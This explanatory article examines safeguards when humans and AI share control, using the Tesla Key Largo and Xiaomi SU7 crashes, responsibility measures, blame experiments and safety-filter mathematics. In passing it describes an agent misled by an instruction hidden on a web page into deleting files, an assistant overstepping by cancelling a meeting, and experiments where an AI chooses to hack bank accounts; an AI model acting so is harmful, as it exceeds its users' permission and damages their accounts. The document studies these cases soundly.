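# Harm safeguards that work whether a human or an AI acted

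## What it means for a person and an AI to share control

Many machines and online services now take commands from both a person and an AI system. Software in a car can steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for the trip. An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out multi-step tasks, can send email and move files from its user's account. When shared control causes harm, it can take years to settle whether the person or the software was at fault. Some safeguards respond only to the situation and the action, so they work the same way whoever acted, while others turn on, turn off or change settings depending on who seems to be acting.

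### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver assistance package that combines automatic steering within the lane with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the software kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

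According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the Tesla's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The car did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the impact, without giving a cause. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it. According to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo survived with severe injuries.

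McGee told the police "I was driving", and that he had been using cruise control. Both were true. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about whether his foot on the accelerator had switched off both the software's control of speed and the emergency braking. That dispute matters a great deal to a lawsuit, but the two people by the roadside needed the car to stop, and the physics of stopping is the same whoever set the speed. Can a safeguard protect a pedestrian without anyone knowing who acted?

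The case raises the question but doesn't settle it, because nobody has shown that better emergency braking would have saved Benavides. One of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the braking should have triggered, and the defence argued, according to the Miami Herald, that no crash avoidance technology in 2019 could have prevented the accident.

### Sharing and trading

The standard vocabulary comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work on the remote operation of undersea vehicles. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times, with a handover in between.

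Four decades later, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) applied the distinction to cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Steering can be shared when a motor applies a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, so that the two forces together turn the car. Adaptive cruise control is traded control, since the driver hands over control of the speed, supervises, and takes back control with a pedal. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, is also traded control, but the machine takes over without the driver's request.

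De Winter and colleagues apply the terms to each control input separately, so more than one term can apply to the same car. On Card Sound Road, the software controlled the steering while McGee controlled at least part of the speed with the accelerator. Both were therefore driving at the same time, and the car's path depended on what each did.

Engineers' notation shows how differently the two arrangements treat the source, meaning whoever or whatever issued a command. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a mathematical treatment of traded control, a variable has the value H when the human has control and A when the autonomous agent has it, and only one of them can have it at any moment. Blended control is messier. *Flip Co-op* (2025) describes a common method in which the controller takes the person's joystick or steering input as a noisy estimate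 of what the person wants, and executes a weighted combination of that input and the machine's own choice. In its simplest form:

u = w · u_H + (1 − w) · u_A

Here u_H is the human's command, u_A is the machine's, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the human commands 10 degrees of steering to the left, the machine commands 2, and w is one half, the car steers 6 degrees to the left. Even perfect records could not attribute that angle to the human or the machine alone, because it combines both commands.

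Systems that only advise fall outside the distinction. De Winter and colleagues leave out warnings and decision support because the human still decides and acts alone. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a survey of 55 systems, Cimolino and Graham (2022) also leave out a maps application that only suggests destinations. But they use "shared control" more loosely, and include a Tesla feature that drives from on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision, which is traded control under the 1978 definitions.

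Much current software does something between advising and acting. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models this shared control in three steps: one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the evaluation determines what happens. The AI may give advice that the person is free to ignore, or it may request authorization and wait. The model treats direct execution by the human, by the AI, or by each in turn as special cases with no evaluation. The outcome also depends on the person's attention. For example, an attentive user accepts or rejects a suggestion to cross a bridge, but an inattentive user may miss it, and the system then falls back on some other behaviour.

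### Driver assistance, copilots and agents

The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 to 5. The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, features provide driver assistance, and the person remains the driver the whole time and must watch the road and correct the system. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, while a Level 2 feature handles both. Automated driving starts at Level 3, where the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, although at Level 3 itself a person must be ready to take over on request. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, as is its newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), despite its name.

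A level describes the role each party ought to play. Manufacturers assign it based on what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could verify it. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role of being ready to take over. "Level 2" therefore defines McGee's duties but doesn't show what he or the software did in the last five seconds. The standard also discourages the phrase "the driver has control", because "control" has one meaning in engineering and several in law.

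SAE International excludes AEB from the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car at any level may have it. The definition doesn't tie emergency braking to a particular kind of driver, so it is an obvious candidate for a safeguard that works regardless of who is acting. A manufacturer can still make the braking depend on who is driving, and the parties in the Key Largo case dispute, among other things, whether Tesla had done so.

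A software copilot proposes or makes changes to something a person is also working on, such as a program or a report. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It puts copilots at the lowest level, where the user plans the work and must approve the system's suggestions before they take effect. By the driving researchers' definition, this is closer to advice than to shared control. At the next level, the user and agent work in parallel on the same computer and may write in the same document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. They can then both share and trade control within a few minutes.

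Semi-autonomous agents can leave the user with even less control. At the consultant level, the user may have no direct way to take over and can only pause the agent or send it messages. Semi-autonomous agents are now in ordinary use. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, rather than the user, would review the agent's actions by default on most subscriptions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The same account may therefore, in one afternoon, run commands that the classifier allowed, commands that the user approved and commands that the user typed.

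Users rarely spell out where their permission ends. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. If the user asks only for an organised week, the assistant may reasonably move a routine appointment but may overstep by cancelling an important meeting. A colleague would receive the same cancellation from the same address whether the user or the assistant sent it.

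Software leaves more time to stop or reverse a harmful action than a car does. When a person and an AI steer a car together, their forces on the wheel combine within fractions of a second, and a collision can't be undone. Commands to an account usually arrive one after another, and the account's operator can delay many of them or reverse them afterwards.

### Safeguards with and without the source

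Let x stand for the state of the world when a command arrives: positions and speeds on a road, files and balances in an account. Let u stand for the action commanded. A source-independent safeguard is a rule that takes these two inputs and no others:

φ(x, u)

Its output is what actually takes effect. That may be u itself, a milder action in its place, a delay or a refusal. A source-dependent safeguard has a third input, the source s, which is the human, the AI or a mixture of both:

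φ(x, u, s)

To tell them apart, hold x and u fixed and vary s. If the output ever changes, the safeguard is source-dependent.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) uses notation from control engineering to describe a safety filter, a component that checks each command before it takes effect. It writes the filter as a function of the state and the "task policy", which is whatever chooses the candidate action. The task policy in a robot is usually a program, but the paper keeps the same general form for people driving with a steering wheel and pedals in a racing simulator. The form is deliberately general because such filters, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes them, aim to keep any autonomous task policy safe.

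Electric car windows give an everyday example of each rule. The safeguard that makes a closing window stop and reverse when it hits a hand, found in many cars, is an example of φ(x, u) because it works the same way whoever pressed the switch. The child lock is an example of φ(x, u, s). It disables the rear switches but not the driver's, so the same command to lower a rear window works from the front seat and fails from the back.

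Rules that depend on whether a person or an AI acted are also common where the stakes are higher. The cruise control in McGee's car did not brake while the driver was overriding it, and the dashboard displayed a message to that effect about a minute before the crash. Claude Code's automated check has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The agent can never get approval for these in auto mode, but the user can run the same command by typing it. Both designs have a rationale, since a driver may need to accelerate out of danger and the owner of some code is entitled to send it anywhere.

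Such rules have a weakness, however, because no device observes s directly. Each relies on a proxy, such as a pedal, a switch or a login, and when the proxy does not match the source, the safeguard may be in the wrong setting. The child lock responds to the seat and not to the passenger's age, so an adult in the back cannot open the window either. McGee's foot on the accelerator signalled that a human was in command while his eyes were on the floor.

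A rule can also depend on the source through x without anyone noticing. If an engineer lists "accelerator pressed" among the facts about the car's state, the cruise control rule looks source-independent when it isn't. The definition works only if x is limited to the facts on which the harm depends. For harm to a pedestrian, those are speed, distance and grip, and the pedal matters only through its effect on speed.

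### Four jobs

Arguments about crashes like McGee's tend to mix up four tasks. The first is preventing the harm, which here means stopping the car short of the Tahoe. The second is limiting or reversing the harm. A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the Tesla would have carried about half as much at 45 mph as at 62. In software, reversal can be complete, as when a deleted folder is restored intact. The third is compensation, which means paying for Angulo's injuries and the Benavides family's loss. The fourth is assigning blame, which means deciding whether McGee, Tesla or both did wrong, and in what share.

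Blame by definition requires attribution, which means deciding whether the human or the AI caused a harm. The other jobs don't inherently require it, but institutions often do. For example, Benavides's estate sued Tesla in April 2021. In June 2025, more than six years after the crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida was still deciding which claims a jury would hear, and any compensation from Tesla still depended on the argument about fault.

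Prosecutors and safety investigators are handling a more recent crash separately. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside her house. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told the police the self-driving software was on. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also states that the software was engaged, but the vehicle's data indicated that he had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter two weeks before that report came out, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB is still investigating so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar crashes.

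The central question about safeguards under shared control is whether they can prevent, reverse and compensate for harm without establishing whether the person or the AI acted. A car heading for a house at 70 mph is equally dangerous whether a driver or a program is controlling it, which suggests that they can. But the driver has a legitimate power to overrule the machine, and a safeguard that ignores who is acting might take that power away. The need for attribution in prevention also depends on the time scale. The brakes have to act within a second or two, before anyone could investigate, while the engineers who design the next car may well need to know whether a pedal or a program produced the speed.

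## Why it is often unclear who acted

The parties to the Card Sound Road case had the driver's account and the car's data, but they still disagreed about what the software was controlling when the Tesla hit the Tahoe. Missing records are only one reason it can be unclear who acted. A system can also hide this by how it combines commands, hands over control and identifies its users, and sometimes the question stays open even when every fact is known.

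### Commands that merge

When a car averages the driver's steering angle and the motor's, a final angle of 6 degrees could come from 10 degrees by the driver and 2 by the motor, 4 by the driver and 8 by the motor, or 6 by each. A log that stores only the final angle can't show which of them steered more.

Storing both commands would distinguish these histories, but the commands influence each other. The driver feels the motor through the wheel and may yield to it or push back, so part of the driver's command is a response to the machine's.

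Suppose the log is complete, the human commanded 10 and the machine 2, and the car leaves its lane at any angle above 4 degrees. If the machine had commanded zero, the angle would have been 5 and the car would still have left the lane, but if the human had commanded zero, the angle would have been 1 and the car would have stayed in. Only the human's command made the difference. On a slightly wider road, where the car leaves its lane only above 5.5 degrees, it would have stayed in if either of them had commanded zero. Each command then made the difference, although the human and the machine did the same thing as before. The answer also depends on treating zero as the proper command, which is wrong on a bend.

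### Control that changes hands at the last moment

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and three university students died. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 116 km/h using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's highway assistance system.

Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces Xiaomi's published timeline. The driver switched the system on at 22:27:17. It issued a distraction alert a minute later, and at 22:36:48 it prompted the driver to hold the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. At 22:44:25 the driver took over, steered 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, at an estimated 97 km/h.

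The driver therefore took control about one second after the warning and one to three seconds before the impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports that no more than three seconds passed between the warning and the impact. It compares this with an average response time of 2.3 seconds to an imminent alert and with Chinese government guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover.

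In the Xiaomi SU7 crash, the human was driving at the moment of impact, but the software had chosen the speed and path for the 17 minutes before the warning. Both also braked. In *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, Shen reports Xiaomi's account that the car began to slow and the driver then continued to slow it. The separate automatic emergency braking system did nothing, and according to TechNode, Xiaomi had not designed it to respond to barriers.

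Almost all of this comes from Xiaomi, which has an interest in the answer. The car's owner, whose fiancée was among the dead, doubted the company's statement. The city of Tongling set up an investigation, and more than 16 months later 虎嗅网's *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (2026) still left the cause to the official findings. Xiaomi changed the software before fault was settled. In September 2025 it recalled 116,887 SU7s because the highway assistance might not recognise or respond adequately to extreme scenarios, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025). The recall concerns a weakness in the whole fleet and doesn't establish what caused the Anhui crash.

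Late handovers still happen. *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议* (黄, 2026) describes a driver on another Chinese expressway whose assistance system switched off at 120 km/h, about 10 metres behind a lorry, a distance the car would cover in 0.3 seconds. A team under a former Tongji University professor found in simulator tests that an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the system's prompt and the crash, while drivers needed 2.3 seconds to take over effectively. Li Xiang, the chief executive of the carmaker Li Auto, has said that such an instant exit fully complies with the rules, but that nearly half of accidents with these systems happen at the moment of takeover.

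### How far back to look

Anyone who counts crashes "with driver assistance" has to decide how recently the assistance must have been on. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a reporting order first issued in 2021, required companies to treat a crash as involving driver assistance if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Tesla, in its published safety statistics, counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact.

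The Xiaomi timeline shows how much this choice matters. The table sets the impact at 22:44:27 and changes only when the driver takes over.

| Driver takes over at | Time before impact | On at impact? | Counted with a 5-second window? | Counted with a 30-second window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:44:25 (as happened) | 2 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22:44:15 | 12 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| 22:43:50 | 37 seconds | No | No | No |

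A rule based only on the instant of impact would have classed the real crash as ordinary human driving. It would do the same for the Card Sound Road crash, where Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the collision. Both windows in use avoid that mistake, and they give different results only for the middle row.

A longer window includes more crashes in which the software created a danger and then switched off, but it also includes crashes like that of a driver who turns the system off, leaves the highway and runs a red light 20 seconds later. Either window would count a crash in which someone else drove into the back of a car that was using its assistance system correctly. The windows help researchers find crashes worth studying by identifying those in which the software was on recently, but they can't establish that the software caused them.

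### One login for two actors

An agent that works in someone's browser uses that person's logged-in session. The website receives the same credentials from the same computer whether the person clicks or the agent does. A coding agent started in a terminal normally runs with the programmer's permissions and can use the access keys stored on that machine. The cloud provider's log then shows both the programmer's and the agent's actions under the programmer's identity.

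Suppose such a log shows that the programmer's account deleted 4,000 files at 14:05. The programmer may have typed the command, approved it without reading it, or asked the agent to free up some space and let it choose the files. Or a stranger may have misled the agent with an instruction hidden on a web page. The log entry can be identical in all four cases, although the programmer's role in the deletion ranges from full to almost none.

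Giving the agent its own account would distinguish commands a person typed from commands the agent issued. It wouldn't show whether the agent issued a command because someone carelessly approved it, someone made a vague request, or a stranger tricked the agent. A company can also accept that an agent was involved but dispute that it was the cause, as Amazon did when it attributed a December 2025 outage involving its coding agent Kiro to misconfigured access settings.

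### Harms that need two failures

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry's trailer, killing the car's occupant. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the street. The car's software determined a few seconds beforehand that it should brake but did not, and the back-up driver braked too late. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) points out that in each crash the human and the machine should both have acted and neither did.

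If either the human driver or the AI had braked in time, the victim might have lived. Even if the sequence of events is fully known, each side can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the death, so better logs wouldn't end the argument.

When an AI agent proposes a payment to the wrong account and the user carelessly approves it, neither mistake alone would have caused the harm.

刘 (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that in September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court told courts to support claims against the driver and the manufacturer or seller together when a vehicle defect and the driver's fault combine to cause the same damage. Courts may also require whoever holds the car's data to supply complete records of driving events. The victim no longer has to pick one defendant, but still has to show a defect.

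### Formal measures of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make attribution exact. Under the simplest test, counterfactual dependence, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. If a crash happened only because both the driver and the software failed, both failures count as causes under this test.

The but-for test fails when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Suppose a shared folder disappears at the next synchronisation if anyone has marked it for deletion, and both the user and the agent have marked it. The folder would still have disappeared if only one of them had marked it. By the but-for test, neither of them caused the loss, which can't be right.

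Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) solves this by counting. If an act is a cause of the harm at all, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that act. For the folder's loss to depend on the user's mark, someone would have to remove the agent's mark. That is one change, so k = 1 and the user's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The agent's is also 1/2. If an automatic clean-up rule had marked the folder too, k would be 2 and each of the three would have a degree of 1/3. In the two-failure crash nothing else needs to change, so k = 0, and the driver and the software each have a degree of 1.

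These degrees aren't shares, since in the crash they add up to 2. The formula can't supply the percentages a court needs to divide damages, which must add up to 100%, like the 67% for McGee and 33% for Tesla that the Card Sound Road jury chose in August 2025. It also doesn't account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge with a separate measure of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible.

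Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a model for teams in which an AI decides when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it is unsure. They begin with the decision to use such a team at all. Let a stand for using the team and a′ for leaving every decision to a human. The blameworthiness of choosing a is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

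δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

If the team gets 8% of decisions wrong and humans alone would get 5% wrong, δ is 0.03. A discount factor then reduces this figure to account for the money or effort the team saves.

The model assigns responsibility for a single bad outcome based partly on whether a human deciding alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases to the human are responsible. If the human would have made the same mistake and the AI did pass the case on, the human is responsible. If the human would have made the same mistake but never saw the case, the model still assigns responsibility to the AI and the designer, although asking the human would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend this because they think an AI should always consider whether asking for help would reduce the risk.

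The Xiaomi crash exposes a gap in this scheme if the obstacle warning counts as the moment when the AI passed the case to the driver. The model includes whether the AI asked for help, but not how late it asked. If a human driving alone would also have hit the barrier, the model assigns the crash to the driver, whether the warning came one second or thirty seconds before the takeover.

All three methods need information about events that never happened. The but-for test needs a reliable account of what the car would have done had one party acted differently, which in a crash depends on the grip of the tyres and the driver's likely reaction. Chockler and Halpern's measure also needs a full list of the other contributing causes, because overlooking one clean-up rule changes the result from 1/2 to 1/3. Qi and colleagues' model needs error rates for the team and for humans alone, plus the decision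 a human would have made in the particular case. They tested it on essay marking, with GPT-4 in place of one of two human markers, and the human decision was available because two people had already scored every essay. An expressway crash has no such comparison, because nobody drives the same stretch again without the software.

Even the ordinary data is collected too late to prevent harm. The car had a few seconds at most between the warning and hitting the barrier. Xiaomi sent a team to Tongling the day after the crash and gave the police its logs the day after that.

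### How people assign blame

Psychologists have studied how juries, customers and voters judge blame, which they do without formulas. Awad and Levine asked people about imaginary cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and was supposed to step in after a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role in the death on 100-point scales.

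When the main driver was steering safely and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine. But when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and the human's ratings were 16.9 points higher than the machine's in the first study, which had 786 participants. The machine's ratings also depended on whether the other driver was human. As main driver, it was rated 68 when the second driver was another machine and 57 when the second driver was a human, although it behaved identically in both cases.

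The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. When 375 participants read realistic newspaper articles instead of bare descriptions, the gap was 10.7 points. In a representative US survey of 2,000 people who read the same kind of article, the gap was only 2.6 points, on ratings that averaged around 66. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly in such cases, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning.

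People sometimes blame an AI more than its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In the second, with about 160 people, blame depended on who had chosen the hacking. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, the user's blame averaged 87 out of 100 and the AI's 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's blame rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

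Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A human who chose to hack accounts after an AI had asked only for money received about 94 points of blame, some 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice. Blame also changed when the story presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. The blame on a user who had asked only for money then fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different.

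*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, in which a human and a machine acted independently in stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and to the same extent whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one went with less blame for the other.

The duty to monitor can't fully explain why this differs from Awad and Levine's result. One of their two drivers always had to watch the other, while Meier's agents worked separately, but Awad and Levine's participants blamed the human more whether the human was the main driver or the monitor.

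Merely having the option to take over also attracts blame. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared autonomous systems with and without a manual mode. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Those told that the car had a manual mode the owner had chosen not to use condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. Similar experiments on surgery, X-rays and investment showed the same pattern. Arnestad and colleagues report that the effect appears even when the person has no time to use the option, as in a crash.

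### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The 2018 Uber crash also fits the description, since a prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability while the back-up driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

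Arnestad and colleagues come closest to testing the idea, because a person given a manual mode but no time to use it only appears to have control. Their results support Elish's view that blame shifts toward the human. But in the experiments that Dinerstein describes, participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human, so the human took only part of the blame.

Awad and Levine's evidence supports Elish's argument about misplaced blame less directly, because their human driver had made a real mistake and so extra blame on the human isn't clearly misplaced. Carro and Lagnado found the opposite pattern when an AI picks harmful means to an innocent end, which suggests that an ordinary user of an agent is less exposed to blame than a driver or an operator whose job is to step in.

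All of these experiments asked members of the public to judge short stories in which the facts were certain. Elish's cases depend on how companies, investigators and the press arrive at a version of the facts. After the Anhui crash, for example, the public learned from the carmaker within three days that the driver had been distracted and had taken over before the impact.

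## Safety filters that check a command whatever its source

In the last second or two before a crash, a car's computers can measure speeds and distances, but not who is at fault. A safety filter needs only those measurements. It predicts where a command would lead and changes the command if it would cause a failure that a different one could avoid.

### From the failure set to the safety value

An engineer who builds a safety filter starts by writing down which states of the world count as failure. For a car with an obstacle ahead, these are the states in which it has hit the obstacle. A safety margin, g(x), measures how far a state x is from failure, and is negative once failure has happened. The failure set is therefore

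F = {x : g(x) < 0}

In the racing experiments by Oh and colleagues, g is the distance from the car to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller.

The margin describes only the present, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee safety. A car moving at 20 m/s with 20 m of clear road ahead has a margin of 20 m, but if it needs 25 m to stop, braking can't prevent the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety*, the basic problem of the field is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state where harm is unavoidable.

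The filter therefore uses a safety value, V(x), which is the smallest margin the car would have from now on if it responded as well as possible. The states in which V is zero or more form the safe set, and they are the only states from which some response avoids failure.

Computing V doesn't require a list of every possible future, because the value at one moment follows from the value at the next. If f(x, u) is the state one time step after command u, then

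V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

In words, the worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin after the best next command, whichever is smaller. The same reasoning gives a value to any particular command:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u)) }

Q is the worst margin if the car carries out u for one step and responds as well as possible after that.

The filter's monitor computes these values many times a second. The fallback is a policy that always gives the command with the highest Q, such as full braking. Designs differ mainly in when the fallback intervenes and how much of the original command they keep.

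### Braking for an obstacle 40 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 m ahead. It can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the filter checks every 0.1 s. The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

The best response is to brake fully at once, which would stop the car 15 m short of the obstacle, so V = 15 m.

A last-resort filter passes every command unchanged until V reaches zero, then gives the fallback full control. If the car coasts, it covers 2 m per step without slowing down, so V falls from 15 m to 13, then 11, and so on. The filter does nothing for 0.7 s and then applies the brakes at full force. The step length matters because V drops from 1 m to −1 m between two checks. A filter that checked only V would brake one step too late and hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. A filter that checked Q for the requested command would brake one step earlier and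 stop the car 1 m short.

A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It takes its name from control barrier functions, a branch of control theory that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out with applications to cars and walking robots. Instead of waiting for V to run out, it limits how fast V can fall. Of all the commands that satisfy

Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

it selects the one closest to the command it received. The parameter γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the next value must be at least 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 m, and with γ = 0.8 it must be at least 12 m.

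| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance left | New stopping distance | Next value | Passes with γ = 0.9? | Passes with γ = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 37.99 m | 25.50 m | 12.49 m | No | Yes |
| Coast | 38.00 m | 25.00 m | 13.00 m | No | Yes |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 38.01 m | 24.50 m | 13.51 m | Yes | Yes |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 38.04 m | 23.04 m | 15.00 m | Yes | Yes |

With γ = 0.9, a request to accelerate fails the test, and so does coasting. The filter brakes at about 2 m/s², the gentlest braking that passes. It does this whether the request came from a driver or a cruise controller, because the request enters the calculation only as a number. If the same request continues, the braking increases to about 5.4 m/s² after one second and approaches 8 m/s² as V shrinks towards zero.

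With γ = 0.8, the filter doesn't intervene yet. A lower γ gives the driver more freedom now but requires harder braking later, and γ = 0 allows any command that leaves the next value at zero or above. The effect of γ depends on the length of the time step. Oh and colleagues used 0.7, but their filter ran 30 times a second, so over a tenth of a second V could fall to 0.7³, or about a third, of its starting value. That is far more permissive than the 0.9 in this example.

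### Why the guarantee holds for any source

To prove this, suppose V(x) is zero or more now. The fallback's command has a Q equal to V(x), which is at least γ · V(x), so the barrier filter has at least one acceptable command. Whichever acceptable command it selects, the next value is at least γ · V(x), and therefore also zero or more. The same argument applies to every later step.

The proof doesn't depend on who requested the command or why. A skilled driver, a sleeping driver and a faulty program may request different commands, but the filter applies the same limit to all of them. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) present a related design as a way to bring both humans and potentially unsafe learned controllers into safety-critical systems.

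The guarantee holds only if the car starts in the safe set and the filter uses the right physics. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s, V is already −15 m, and braking can only reduce the speed of the impact. On a wet road where the brakes provide only 4 m/s², the stopping distance in the example doubles to 50 m and the true V is −10 m, but a filter that assumes dry asphalt still computes 15 m.

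The failure set has to include the danger in question. Xiaomi had not designed the emergency braking in its SU7 to respond to barriers, and calculating stopping distance does not help with an obstacle that the system does not respond to. The filter must also be impossible to override. If pressing the accelerator cancels its intervention, as it can in some production cars, the proof no longer applies from that moment.

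Other people are harder to handle, because f(x, u) has to predict what they will do. If an engineer assumes that everyone nearby will do the worst possible thing, two cars can never drive side by side, since either could swerve into the other at any time. Oh and colleagues rejected that assumption because it would have made overtaking impossible, and accepted that their filter could not guarantee there would be no collisions.

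The last difficulty is computing V. Exact methods can handle about six continuous variables, and a realistic racing car has many more. Engineers therefore train a neural network to approximate V, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the approximation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on examples spread uniformly around the boundary of the safe set with networks trained on trajectories that only just avoid failure. After a short training run, the smaller network had a failure rate of 66% with uniform examples and 30% with the near-failures. Longer training narrowed the gap and brought the rate down to 8%. The network trained on uniform examples tended to err by classing unsafe states as safe.

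Dallas and colleagues then put their filter in a real car with electronic steering and motors, on a closed course. A driver tried to race around an oval with 12 m turns, and the car had to stay within 3 m of the centre line. The filter left the driver's commands mostly alone on the straights. Before the turns it cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm, which slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and near the edges it changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees). The car stayed on the track throughout, but when one turn was simulated with the driver's unfiltered inputs, the car crossed the outer edge. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, though it comes from one small track with no other traffic.

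### Checking after the blend

When a car or robot blends a human's commands with a machine's, a safety filter can check the two separately or check the combination, but only checking the combination protects people.

Suppose a car must steer at least 6 degrees left or right to clear an obstacle straight ahead. The human steers 10 degrees left and the AI steers 10 degrees right. Both commands are safe, so a filter that checks them separately passes both. If the car then follows their equally weighted average, which is zero, it drives straight into the obstacle. Each party can truthfully say that its own command would have avoided the crash.

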